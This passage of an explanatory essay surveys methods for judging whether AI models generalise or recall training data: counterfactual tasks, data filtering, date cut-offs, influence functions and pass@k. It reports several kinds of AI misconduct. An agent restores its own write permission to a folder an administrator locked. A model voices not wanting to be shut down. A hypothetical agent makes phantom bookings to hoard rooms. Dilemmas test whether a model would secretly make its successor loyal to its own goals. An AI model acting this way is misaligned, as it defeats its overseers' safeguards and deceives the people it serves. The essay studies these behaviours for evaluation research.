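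Success on this test shows that a model can combine skills in new ways, which Boden calls combinational creativity, but not that it has a new skill. Developers can also train models for the test, so Yu and colleagues released only a tenth of their skills and topics. A follow-up, *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024), fine-tunes models on passages that combine one group of skills and tests them on another group.

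An evaluator could try the same calculation on an agent's actions, but the independence assumption would be much less accurate. Nearly every agent that opens a file goes on to read it, so multiplying the frequencies of the two actions would make a common sequence look rare. Counting whole sequences in the logs would be safer.

### Measured distance from the training problems

The training text behind Skill-Mix can only be estimated. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, control part of what a model has met by training it themselves. They wrote 40 templates that generate mathematics problems along with their answers. They then trained a model on some problems and tested it on others at three distances, named after Boden's three types of creativity:

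- Exploratory problems are larger versions of the training problems. For example, the model trains on counting rectangles in an octagon and is tested on a twelve-sided figure.
- Compositional problems need two skills that the model practised separately. It trains on finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and on finding the roots of polynomials, and is tested on the greatest common divisor of two polynomials.
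- Transformative problems look like the training problems, but the practised method fails or becomes impractical.

One of the transformative problems is to solve x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x − 4 = 0. The training problems of this kind have roots that are fractions, which the model can find by listing the possible fractions and trying each one. Here the only candidates are ±1, ±2 and ±4, and none of them works. But substituting x = t − 2/t turns the equation into

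t⁵ − 32/t⁵ = 4

This is a quadratic equation in t⁵, with solutions 8 and −4. Either one gives x = ⁵√8 − ⁵√4, or about 0.196.

Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 1,000 problems at a time. On logic puzzles, its accuracy rose by 61 points at the difficulty it had practised and by 53 points at a higher one. In geometry, it rose by 31 points at the practised difficulty and by 8 at the higher one. Practice also raised accuracy on one polygon skill from 13% to about 80%, but accuracy on most combinations of practised skills rose by about 6 points or less, and accuracy on problems combining divisors and roots did not improve.

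On transformative problems, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. It rose by 10 points in one setting, but when Sun and colleagues read the solutions, they found that the model was still using the old method on variants simple enough for that method to work. On problems about the rank of a matrix, the model solved 70% of the transformative versions before training and 40% afterwards. Without the score from before training, an evaluator might have credited the training with the 40%.

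The 70% is also a reminder that these distances are measured from the 1,000 practice problems, not from all the model's training data. Mathematicians have known the substitution in the example for centuries, and the pretraining text may well explain it, so a model that used it would be departing from its recent practice but not necessarily using an idea that was new to it.

Sun and colleagues also tested four larger models without extra training, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini. The models' accuracy was close to perfect on the simplest problems and fell towards zero on the most complex. Lacking a suitable method did not explain all the errors, since even at the lowest complexity about 38% of the wrong answers came after the model had reached the right one and then replaced it. As matrices got larger, calculation made up less of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning (under 40%, down from about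 65%) and guessing made up more, although its calculations became more accurate.

All of these models date from mid-2025 or earlier. An AI model has since found the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, so the near-zero scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. The design is still useful because it scores each distance separately.

### Changed rules

A simpler way to make a remembered answer wrong is to keep the task but change a convention. In ordinary arithmetic, 45 + 36 = 81. In base 9, a column carries at nine instead of ten, so 5 + 6 is one nine with two left over. You write 2 and carry 1, which gives 82. A model that has memorised the ordinary sum will answer 81.

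In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) changed the usual rules of 11 tasks and called the altered versions counterfactual. One used a programming language identical to Python except that it numbers the items in a list from 1 instead of 0. Another swapped the knights and bishops at the start of a chess game. GPT-4 and three other models of the time usually did better than chance on the altered tasks, but consistently worse than on the originals. In arithmetic, some scores fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero.

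A model could fail because it misread the new rule, so Wu and colleagues added a comprehension check to each task, such as asking which number follows another in base 9. GPT-4 usually passed the checks, so misreading does not explain most of its lower scores.

Greater difficulty is harder to rule out as an explanation. Base-11 addition uses an extra digit, and a musician who transposes a melody may first recall it in the usual key and then shift every note. But models did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10 but rarer. This is the best evidence that difficulty is not the whole explanation, because practice explains the pattern more easily.

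Scores on altered tasks can also be too high. In one of the logic tasks, Wu and colleagues made premises false by replacing words, for example turning statements about dogs into statements about headphones. A model could swap the words back and recall the original answer. Wu and colleagues also chose conditions that were less common than the usual ones but not new. Base-9 arithmetic, for example, appears in textbooks. Success on these tasks is therefore evidence of flexibility, but not of a new answer.

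Chess has a ready-made rule change in Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back row so that memorised openings are useless. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a network that plays standard chess at grandmaster level without searching ahead, but is closer to amateur level at Chess960. To find out whether it still recognises human concepts there, they had experts label 240 Chess960 positions, 40 for each of six concepts, such as control of the centre. They then trained probes, small classifiers that try to detect a concept from the network's internal activity. (Schut and colleagues' work on AlphaZero went the other way and looked for concepts that people lack.)

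Lomasov and colleagues found that probes trained on standard chess were less accurate on Chess960. Their summary gives the fall as 10–20%, but their detailed results show falls of 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points, with an average of 7.6. They conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns instead of understanding.

One of their control conditions weakens that conclusion. If the network represented the concepts well in Chess960 but in a different form, probes trained on Chess960 positions should have done better than probes trained on standard ones. For several concepts they did worse. With one method, accuracy for knight outposts (squares where a knight is hard to dislodge) was 67.9% for probes trained on standard chess and 58.9% for probes trained on Chess960. Lomasov and colleagues suggest that Chess960 positions may be harder for the network to interpret. Having only 240 positions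 to train and test on probably lowered accuracy too.

### What the wrong answers were

A lower score shows that a change mattered, and the wrong answers can help explain why. For example, 45 + 36 is 82 in base 9. If a model answers 81, it has probably recalled the base-10 sum, whereas 83 is more likely a slip in calculation.

*Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) reports that when problems had premises contrary to fact, one model's accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% and a smaller model's fell from 64.2% to 36.0%. The paper attributes this to reciting memorised knowledge, citing the size of the fall and a reading of the models' reasoning. Counting how many of the wrong answers were the memorised ones would give stronger evidence.

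In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) did that count on a different test. They took 100 Wikipedia introductions, such as the one on the Apollo programme, and wrote 12 questions about each. They made ten fictitious versions of every text by replacing the people, places, dates and numbers. They used rules to keep the texts coherent, so that a total still equalled the sum of its parts and events stayed in order. The questions still needed the same reasoning, but some of the correct answers changed.

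All nine models tested did worse on the fictitious texts. On reasoning questions whose answers had changed, accuracy fell by 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points, depending on the model. But only 1.0% to 3.2% of the wrong answers to these questions repeated the real-world fact. Familiarity evidently helped the models, but rarely by supplying the whole answer.

Accuracy was lowest when about half of the details had been replaced, and it partly recovered when all of them had. If the only problem were that unfamiliar names are harder to keep track of, texts with nothing but invented names and numbers should have been the hardest. The result suggests that what a model learned about a familiar name in training can interfere with its use of the information in the text, though Tighidet and colleagues leave the mechanism open.

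### Changed surroundings

Agents rely on habits as well as facts. An agent that has saved its files in the same folder a thousand times will probably try that folder again. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, test what happens when such a habit stops working. Their agents carry out computing tasks by typing commands, and the procedure has three main steps:

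1. Have GPT-5.5 attempt a task several times, keep the task if at least one attempt succeeds, and list what the attempts took for granted, such as being able to write to a certain folder.
2. Change the surroundings so that one of these assumptions is false, without telling the agent and without changing its instructions or the grading.
3. Keep the altered task only if the original reference solution now fails, an adapted solution works, and GPT-5.5 can still succeed at least once.

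The last step is an important control, because failing an impossible task shows nothing. Singh and colleagues then gave seven models five attempts at each task. These are the success rates on the largest of three sets, which has 140 pairs of tasks:

| Model | Original surroundings | Changed surroundings | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 22.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% | 32.6 |
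| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 18.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% | 15.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% | 49.2 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% | 36.4 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% | 40.9 |

A model could score well in the original surroundings and still lose many points when they changed. GPT-5.4-mini started slightly ahead of Kimi-2.6 and ended almost 13 points behind it.

To separate discovering a change from coping with it, Singh and colleagues also ran the altered tasks with a sentence that disclosed the change but gave no advice. They then calculated how much of the lost performance came back:

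share recovered = (disclosed − changed) / (original − changed)

If an agent succeeds on 90% of the original tasks, 60% of the altered ones and 81% when told about the change, then telling it recovers 21 of the 30 points lost, or 70%. The actual average recovery was 71.7%, so most of the loss came from not working out what had changed, and the rest from failing to deal with it. Agents often failed even after noticing that something was wrong. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 both recognised the change in about 80% of runs, but GPT-5.5 revised its strategy in 77.5% of runs and Grok-4.20 in only 47.1%.

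Singh and colleagues kept only changes that broke a working solution, so the drops in performance do not measure how often ordinary changes would make these agents fail. They also built the tasks around GPT-5.5's habits and limits, although more than 90% of the other models' runs encountered the changes too.

Comparing many strategies is another way to tell whether an agent does badly after a rule change because it is rigid or because the change is disruptive. Kejriwal, Thomas and Li (2026), in *Characterizing Robustness of Strategies to Novelty in Zero-Sum Open Worlds*, play fixed strategies against each other before and after a game's rules change. They define the impact of the new rules as the average absolute difference in score over all pairings, because one player's gain is the other's loss and signed differences would cancel out. If a rule change has little effect on most strategies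 but sharply lowers the score of one, that strategy probably depended on the old rule.

Successful adaptation can be unsafe. In one of Singh and colleagues' examples, a folder has become read-only, and an agent may adapt by restoring its own write permission. This is sensible if the restriction is a fault, but it defeats a safeguard if an administrator locked the folder to keep the agent out. Both cases count as successes in the success rate. Singh and colleagues rejected tasks on which they saw reward hacking, and they recommend judging an agent's behaviour as well as its results. However, an evaluator would still have to specify which restrictions the agent may remove.

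### Lookup or general procedure

Changing the conditions can also help explain a harmful behaviour that has already occurred. Suppose the office manager wants to know whether the agent that made phantom bookings was repeating a routine or pursuing a plan. The manager could have the booking system cancel any booking that nobody confirms within an hour. An agent repeating a routine would probably keep making bookings and losing them, whereas one trying to keep rooms in reserve might start confirming them. The manager should first check that the agent can confirm an ordinary booking when asked, because an agent that didn't know how would lose the phantom bookings even if it were trying to keep the rooms.

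Even if the agent adapted, it might have learned to confirm by reading somebody's complaint about a colleague. A system that passes a changed-rules test is less likely to be repeating a stored answer, but the test doesn't show how it produced the new one. If the network is small enough, researchers can inspect its internal workings directly.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 50 is 37. They trained it on 30% of the 113², or 12,769, possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. At first it got the training pairs right and the others wrong, as a lookup table would. After much more training, it got the others right too.

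Inside the trained network, Nanda and colleagues found a general procedure. The network represented each number as an angle, using sines and cosines at a few frequencies, and added the angles with identities from trigonometry:

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

The procedure works for pairs that were not in the training data, because going round the circle once has the same effect as subtracting 113. To check that the network depended on this procedure, the researchers removed the key frequencies from its output. Early in training, this did little harm on the training pairs because the network had memorised them, but late in training it ruined the answers even on those pairs.

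The method is much harder to apply to an agent with billions of weights that does thousands of different tasks. But it is still worth trying, because the small network answered the training pairs correctly both when it was looking them up and when it was calculating. Nobody could have told from those answers alone which it was doing.

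## Tracing a behaviour to its training data

Neel Nanda and colleagues knew where their network's ability to add came from, because its training data contained only sums. A language model's training data covers almost every subject. To find out which part of it caused a behaviour, an evaluator has to ask whether the model would still behave this way if its developers had left that part out.

Searching the training data for text that matches a behaviour does not show which documents caused it. A document can match an agent's plan step for step and still have made no difference, because the agent could have learned the same thing from a thousand others. A document that does not resemble the plan at all may have had a large effect.

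### Training with and without the data

The ideal test is to train the model twice, once with the data and once without, and compare the results. One run of each is not quite enough. Training usually starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, so two models can differ even if their data are identical. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, therefore compare averages over many runs. For a single document x, they define counterfactual memorisation as

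mem(x) = E[M(A(S), x)] over training sets S that contain x − E[M(A(S′), x)] over training sets S′ that do not

Here A is the training procedure, A(S) is the model it produces from S, and E is an average over randomly chosen training sets and the randomness of training. M is the share of tokens in x that the model predicts correctly from the tokens before them.

Suppose four models whose training sets included a certain news story predict 90%, 84%, 88% and 82% of its tokens, an average of 86%. Four models whose training sets lacked it predict 40%, 36%, 44% and 40%, an average of 40%. Then mem(x) is 0.86 − 0.40 = 0.46. General knowledge of English and news stories is enough to predict 40% of the tokens, and the other 46 points come from training on this story.

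Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small models on each of three text collections, giving each model a random quarter of about 2.1 million documents. Any given document was in the training sets of about 100 models and missing from about 300, so the researchers could score every document using the same 400 models. Training new models for each document would have been impractical.

Text in unusual formats scored highest, such as a news item printed in capitals (0.65) and a recipe (0.58). A report about a suspended student in Texas scored 0.28. A routine notice about stock options scored 0.04 because the collection contained many nearly identical notices. Some badly formatted documents also scored low, because even the models that had trained on them could not predict them.

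Duplicates can hide a cause almost completely. Suppose the news story in the example has ten near-identical copies, and one copy is enough for a model to learn it. A model that misses one particular copy has a 0.75⁹ chance, or about 7.5%, of missing the other nine. The average for models trained without that copy rises to 0.925 × 0.86 + 0.075 × 0.40, or about 0.83, and the score falls from 0.46 to 0.03. The score is this low because no single copy was responsible, even though the models still learned the story from their training data.

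To study a behaviour, an evaluator can replace M with b, the rate at which a model shows the behaviour, and replace the document with a whole set of documents T:

effect(T) = average b for models trained with T − average b for models trained without T

Putting all ten copies into T solves the problem of duplicates if someone can find them all. Training a frontier model 400 times is too expensive, so researchers have settled for removing one large block of data from a smaller model's training set, or for estimating the effect without retraining.

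### Removing a topic

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed training text about biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without a filter. The filter began with a list of suspicious terms, which a language model had extracted from 24,453 specialist documents. The strong version dropped every document containing two or more of these terms, which was about 8% of the main training text. In a weaker version, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents from the last stage of training and cleared roughly half of them. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used in training. The researchers repeated some of the remaining text so that the filtered models trained on as much text as the unfiltered ones.

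On the standard multiple-choice test of this knowledge, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, while random guessing would score 25%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore discarded questions that other models could answer from the answer options alone. They also used a second test, which shows the model the options separately and measures the probability it assigns to each. On this test the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on other subjects barely changed.

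A low score can mean that a model lacks the knowledge or that something is suppressing it. Further training helps to distinguish the two, because a model should recover suppressed knowledge much faster than it could learn it from scratch. O'Brien and colleagues compared their filtered models with unfiltered ones that had undergone "circuit breaking", a later stage of training that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes harmful text. They then trained both kinds on Wikipedia text unrelated to biology. The filtered models did not improve, but the circuit-broken models soon regained their dangerous knowledge. They can't have learned it from the new text, so it must have survived the circuit breaking.

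The filtered models also resisted further training on text about the forbidden subject. They were still substantially resistant after 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as the best defences added after pretraining lasted. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this amount of training is not large in absolute terms. Each attack took about 17 hours on two chips. Getting good data may be a bigger obstacle for an attacker, since the specialist documents and accompanying tests reportedly cost over $200,000 to make.

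The filtered models could still understand and use the facts that filtering had removed when the prompt supplied them. They did well on a set of 1,000 questions when each prompt included the abstract of a paper containing the answer. An agent with a search tool could find such abstracts itself.

Filtering may also remove facts more easily than tendencies. In earlier studies, filtering out toxic text sometimes produced models that were easier to provoke into toxicity. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model learns a precise scientific fact from a small number of documents, but can pick up rudeness almost anywhere because it requires no precise knowledge. This is speculation, but if it is right, a behaviour such as concealing a mistake will be much harder to filter out than a laboratory technique.

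### Stopping the data at a date

A developer can also leave everything written after a certain date out of the training data. This removes any later discovery, along with every textbook, joke and exam question about it. Demis Hassabis proposed a famous version of this test in February 2026, which was to train a model on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

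Asking a modern model to pretend it is writing in the past is not good enough. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) reports that up to 20% of outputs, depending on the model, contained disclaimers such as not being familiar with something "as of 1914". Fine-tuning a modern model on period text helped, but readers could still tell its output from real period text. The paper concludes that only pretraining on period text guarantees output free of anachronism.

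Several groups have since done that pretraining. The largest of the early models was talkie, which has 13 billion weights. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, when there were no digital computers. They gave it short Python programming problems, with some sample programs in the prompt and 100 attempts at each problem, and it solved a few. In one case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving every letter five places along the alphabet, and talkie wrote the function that decodes it, which only required changing a plus sign to a minus.

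Talkie wrote that program without having been taught Python, so by the with-and-without test it did not need Python in its training data. But the sample programs supplied the language, and people had understood codes and subtraction long before 1931. All of talkie's correct answers were one-line programs or small changes to the examples, so although they are real generalisation, they are also recombination.

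Attempts to rediscover physics with language models have mostly failed. In *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, a report for China's *Science and Technology Daily*, 张 (2026) writes that the independent researcher Michael Hla trained a model, Machina Mirabilis, on text from before 1900 and hoped it would produce quantum mechanics and relativity. When Hla described the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, the model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of the photon. The model did not develop this idea, and in most attempts it produced plausible period prose but showed no understanding of how the phenomena were related.

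Even the near miss is hard to credit to the model alone. Hla also gave it the thought experiment about a lift that helped Einstein towards general relativity, and choosing that hint requires knowing where the argument leads. Hla's model card, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, states that the standard base model includes some data from after 1900, which is why there is a separate version without it. That version's training ends with a reinforcement learning stage called "discovery RL", which could let later knowledge back in, since whoever defines the reward for a discovery presumably knows what the discovery was.

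Leaks of this kind are the main weakness of date cut-offs. A version of talkie correctly named Franklin Roosevelt as the president in 1936 and listed laws he had signed. The 13-billion-parameter version also gave some details of the Second World War and the United Nations. Levine and colleagues had run a classifier to catch anachronisms, but later text can still get through when a scanned book carries the wrong date or an old book has a new introduction. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) reports modern catalogue numbers, library stamps and web addresses in the scans used.

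Later training can also leak modern habits into a model. Levine and colleagues used a modern Claude model to grade talkie's conversation, and an earlier version of talkie talked in lists after this training. Luo and colleagues took stricter precautions with their own model, TypewriterLM. When they taught it to follow instructions, they accepted a sample answer only if all its words came from a passage published before 1913, apart from a short list of words like "the" and "this".

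Luo and colleagues looked for leaks by measuring how improbable 2,344 historical events between 1700 and 2025 were under their model. The score is the surprisal of the event's description and date divided by the text's length in bytes, so a 100-byte sentence with 120 bits of surprisal scores 1.2. Models with historical cut-offs gave higher scores to events after the cut-off, whereas a modern model's scores stayed fairly flat. This shows that the cut-off had an effect, but an average over hundreds of events can mask a few leaks. They therefore also asked the models for the years of individual events. A correct year for an event after the cut-off suggests a leak, although a model may occasionally guess right.

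A model can also fail because of errors in its training text. Luo and colleagues' model answered 43% of the questions in a test of easy school science, against 77% for a modern model of about half its size. Some of that gap reflects what people did not know in 1913, but some comes from bad scans. In Levine and colleagues' experiments, a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple cleaning raised the figure to 70%. If a model fails to discover relativity, the reason may therefore be poor transcriptions of the physics journals.

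Levine and colleagues dealt with this partly by training a "modern twin" with the same design and amount of computing, but on text from the web. Talkie did worse than its twin on average, and removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the difference. Without the twin, readers could easily have attributed all of Talkie's failures to the age of its training text. These models are also very small by current standards, so their failures are weak evidence about what a larger model could do with the same text.

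Date cut-offs can also help trace more ordinary behaviours to their training data. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes ChronoGPT, a series with one model for every year from 1999 to 2024, each trained only on text available by then. Its makers wanted forecasting models that had not seen text from the period they were predicting. But if a behaviour is missing from every model up to 2016 and present in every later one, an evaluator looking for its source should probably start with the text added in 2017.

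### Estimating the effect without retraining

Influence functions try to predict the result of retraining from a single trained model. They estimate how an output would change if one training example counted slightly more or slightly less. Let f be the quantity of interest, such as the log-probability of a particular answer, and let z be a training example. The estimate is

influence(z) = −(gradient of f) · H⁻¹ · (gradient of the loss on z)

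The gradient of the loss on z describes how training on z would change each of the model's weights, and the gradient of f describes how each weight affects the answer. The Hessian, H, describes how tightly the training data as a whole constrains the weights. Multiplying the result by −1/N estimates the effect of removing z from a training set of N examples.

The method is easiest to follow in a model with one weight. Suppose the training examples are the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, and training sets the weight to their average, 4, which minimises the squared error. With the loss defined as half the squared error, H is 1. The gradient for the example 10 is 4 − 10 = −6, so its influence on the weight is 6. Removing it should change the weight by −6/5, to 2.8. Retraining on 1, 2, 3 and 4 gives 2.5, so the estimated change has the right direction and roughly the right size.

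The 4 has a gradient of 4 − 4 = 0, so its estimated influence is zero, and the estimate for removing both the 10 and the 4 is still 2.8. Retraining on 1, 2 and 3 gives 2, because removing the 4 has no effect while the 10 is present but does once the 10 is gone. Influence functions estimate the effect of each example separately, near the current model, so they can miss effects that appear only when a whole group of examples is removed.

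A language model has billions of weights, which makes H far too large to store, so researchers have to approximate it. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work that found that influence estimates for neural networks require a lot of computation and are fragile. They instead reused their 400 models to measure how training on one document changed performance on another.

Roger Grosse and colleagues nevertheless got the approximation to work on models with up to 52 billion weights in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). The most influential passages tended to share words with the output in smaller models, but were more likely to share its theme in larger ones. When the largest model gave an answer about not wanting to be shut down, the influential passages included some about survival and some about AIs with humanlike emotions. One limitation of the method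 was that a passage lost nearly all its influence if its key phrases appeared in reverse order.

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Laura Ruis and colleagues used influence functions to separate stored facts from procedures. For factual questions, the answer often appeared in the most influential documents, and different questions depended on different documents. For simple mathematics, the answer seldom appeared, and questions of the same type shared influential documents, many of which demonstrated the method with a formula or code. An evaluator who searched only for the answers would have found few of them and might have concluded that the model had worked out the method itself.

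Influence scores are best used to choose which documents to remove in a retraining experiment. A passage about a frightened robot may score highly because it taught the model to resist being shut down, or because it happens to affect the same weights as the passages that did.

### Stories about AI

The training data of language models includes a great deal of text, from science fiction to AI safety research, about AI systems that lie, seize power and refuse to be switched off. If a model learns from this text how an AI is supposed to behave, its misbehaviour might be imitation. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four 6.9-billion-weight models that differed only in the text about AI in their training data.

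One model was trained on ordinary web text. Another was trained on the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out, along with hostile fictional machines such as HAL 9000. The other two were trained on the unfiltered text plus millions of artificial documents, which made up about 1% of the total. One model's documents described AIs behaving badly in high-stakes situations, and the other's described AIs behaving well.

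Tice and colleagues then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of dilemmas with two options. In one dilemma, the AI is designing its successor and must choose whether to make it loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to its own. The artificial documents covered situations like those in the questions drawn from articles. The textbook questions had no matching documents, so they tested whether the effect carried over. These are the rates at which the models chose the bad option:

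| Pretraining text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of bad AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of good AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to questions they had not covered. This is strong evidence that text about AI can shape how a model answers questions about what an AI would do. The evidence that bad examples cause bad behaviour is more mixed. Filtering made the model pick the bad option less often on both sets of questions, as the imitation theory predicts, but adding bad examples raised the rate by only six points on one set and not at all on the other. A model that chose at random would pick the bad option half the time, so a rise from 45% to 51% could also mean the model had become worse at telling the options apart.

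The filter was also too broad to show that stories were the cause. It removed articles about AI products along with novels about murderous computers, and the artificial documents included research papers and news reports as well as fiction. Each version of the text went into only one full training run, which took about 20,000 hours of computing on a high-end chip, so there is no direct measure of how much two identical runs would differ.

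Tice and colleagues then trained all four models in the same further stages to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. With a prompt asking for good conduct, the model trained on text about good AIs chose the bad option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. But the model trained on extra stories about bad AIs now behaved better than the model trained without them. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target. A comparison of only the finished models would therefore have given the impression that the stories simply improved behaviour.

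So a claim that data caused a behaviour has to state the stage at which the behaviour was measured. These models were also too weak to work as agents, and choosing between two written options is very different from carrying out a task over many steps. The good examples did not protect the models against emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that can follow training on a narrow harmful task.

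### What is left after removal

The filtered model in Tice and colleagues' experiment still chose the bad option in 31% of the article questions. Its training data contained very little about AIs that cling to power, but presumably plenty about kings and managers who do. Removing a topic from the data leaves most of the ideas people use to write about it, and a model may be able to recombine them.

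The meeting-room agent that reserved rooms for meetings that did not exist shows how this can mislead. Suppose its makers retrain it twice, once without any complaints about phantom bookings and once without any about towels on sunloungers, and then a third time without either:

| Training text | Runs with phantom bookings |
|---|---|
| Everything | 40% |
| Without phantom bookings | 38% |
| Without sunloungers | 39% |
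| Without either | 5% |

Judged separately, the two groups of documents seem to account for two points and one point. Together they account for 35, because either group is enough to teach the trick. Detecting this requires testing combinations of groups, and the number of combinations doubles with each group added. Twenty groups would give more than a million combinations. Even with models as small as Tice and colleagues', which take 20,000 hours each, testing them all would take about 21 billion hours of computing.

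If the rate had stayed at 40% in the last row, the makers would know that the agent did not need either group of documents. But it might still have learned the strategy rather than invented it, perhaps from documents about people who put coats on cinema seats or companies that register web addresses they never use. To rule this out, the makers would have to remove every example of the strategy, whatever its subject, and a filter based on a list of words can't do that. A language model could judge each document, but somebody would first have to decide whether putting a coat on a seat is similar enough to putting a meeting in a calendar to count as the same strategy.

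If they managed it and the phantom bookings continued, the agent would have put the strategy together from familiar parts, such as the facts that rooms run out, that a booking holds a room and that nobody checks whether a meeting is real. Only the combination would be new to the system. The makers could try removing the parts as well, but an agent that had never read that a booking holds a room would probably be unable to make any bookings, real or phantom.

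## What reinforcement learning adds to the model it starts from

The makers of the meeting-room agent can run the model as it stood before reinforcement learning and count the phantom bookings, which takes less compute than retraining the agent. If the earlier model makes them in one run in 10,000 and the finished agent in 40% of runs, reinforcement learning made a rare behaviour common. If the earlier model cannot make them at all, reinforcement learning created the behaviour. The difference matters for safety because a test before reinforcement learning could have caught the behaviour only if the earlier model was already capable of it.

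The two cases are hard to tell apart because a reward can only strengthen something the model does at least occasionally. Researchers have studied the problem mainly in mathematics and programming, where a program can check each answer and assign the reward. They usually call the model at the start of reinforcement learning the base model, even if it has had further training since pretraining, so "starting model" is a safer term. Some starting models were trained on solutions written by a model that had been through reinforcement learning, so a behaviour found in one of them did not necessarily come from pretraining.

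### At least one success in k attempts

The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If every attempt has the same independent chance p of success, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Evaluators don't know p. They could put the observed success rate in its place, but *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that this gives answers that are too low on average. The standard method is to make n attempts, where n is at least k, count the c successes, and calculate

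estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, so the fraction is the share of possible batches that contain only failures. If 2 of 10 attempts succeed, 56 of the 120 possible batches of three contain only failures. The estimate of pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%, whereas putting 0.2 into the first formula gives 49%. For a benchmark, evaluators average the estimates over all the problems. For a dangerous behaviour, a "success" is an attempt in which the behaviour occurs.

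The choice of k can decide the verdict. Suppose reinforcement learning raises the rate of a behaviour from 1 in 10,000 attempts to 1 in 100:

| | k = 1 | k = 256 | k = 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.01% | 2.5% | 95% |
| Trained model | 1% | 92% | 100% |
| Gap in points | 1 | 90 | 5 |

An evaluator who stopped at 256 attempts would probably conclude that the starting model could not do the task, while one who made 30,000 would see almost no difference between the models. As the number of attempts grows, the gap between the models widens before it closes, so a widening gap does not prove that the starting model lacked the ability.

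### Starting models that catch up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. For mathematics they mainly used Llama-3.1-8B and three Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the starting models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts per problem. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the largest starting model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts per problem.

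Yue and colleagues trained a 7-billion-weight model with 450 steps of reinforcement learning, which raised its accuracy on the training problems from 9.9% to 42.5%. The share of those problems it could solve at least once in 256 attempts fell from 67.2% to 64.3%. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, one model solved 23 at least once before reinforcement learning and 19 afterwards, all of them among the original 23. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning made good solutions more frequent without adding new ways of reasoning. Training on solutions from a stronger model did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

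With so many attempts, a model could get a problem right by luck. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore removed 12 problems that seemed easy to guess, and the pattern held on the other 18. They also read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, and usually found at least one sound solution from each model. The pattern was similar in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

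The overtaking is less widespread than these results suggest. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, Yang (2026) points out that estimates for neighbouring values of k come from the same attempts, so separate error bars can't establish that two curves cross. Yang instead tested whole curves for nine public models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used. At the usual limits on answer length, only one model showed statistically significant overtaking, and only narrowly.

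A limit on answer length can hide what a starting model can do, because starting models tend to write longer answers. At 8,000 tokens, one starting model hit the limit in 30.6% of its answers, compared with 12.2% for its trained version, and did not overtake the trained version. At 32,000 tokens, those rates fell to 5.6% and 0.4%, and the starting model did overtake it. On 1,060 new competition problems with the longer limit, two trained models with 1.5 billion weights fell behind their starting model, but two with 7 billion did not.

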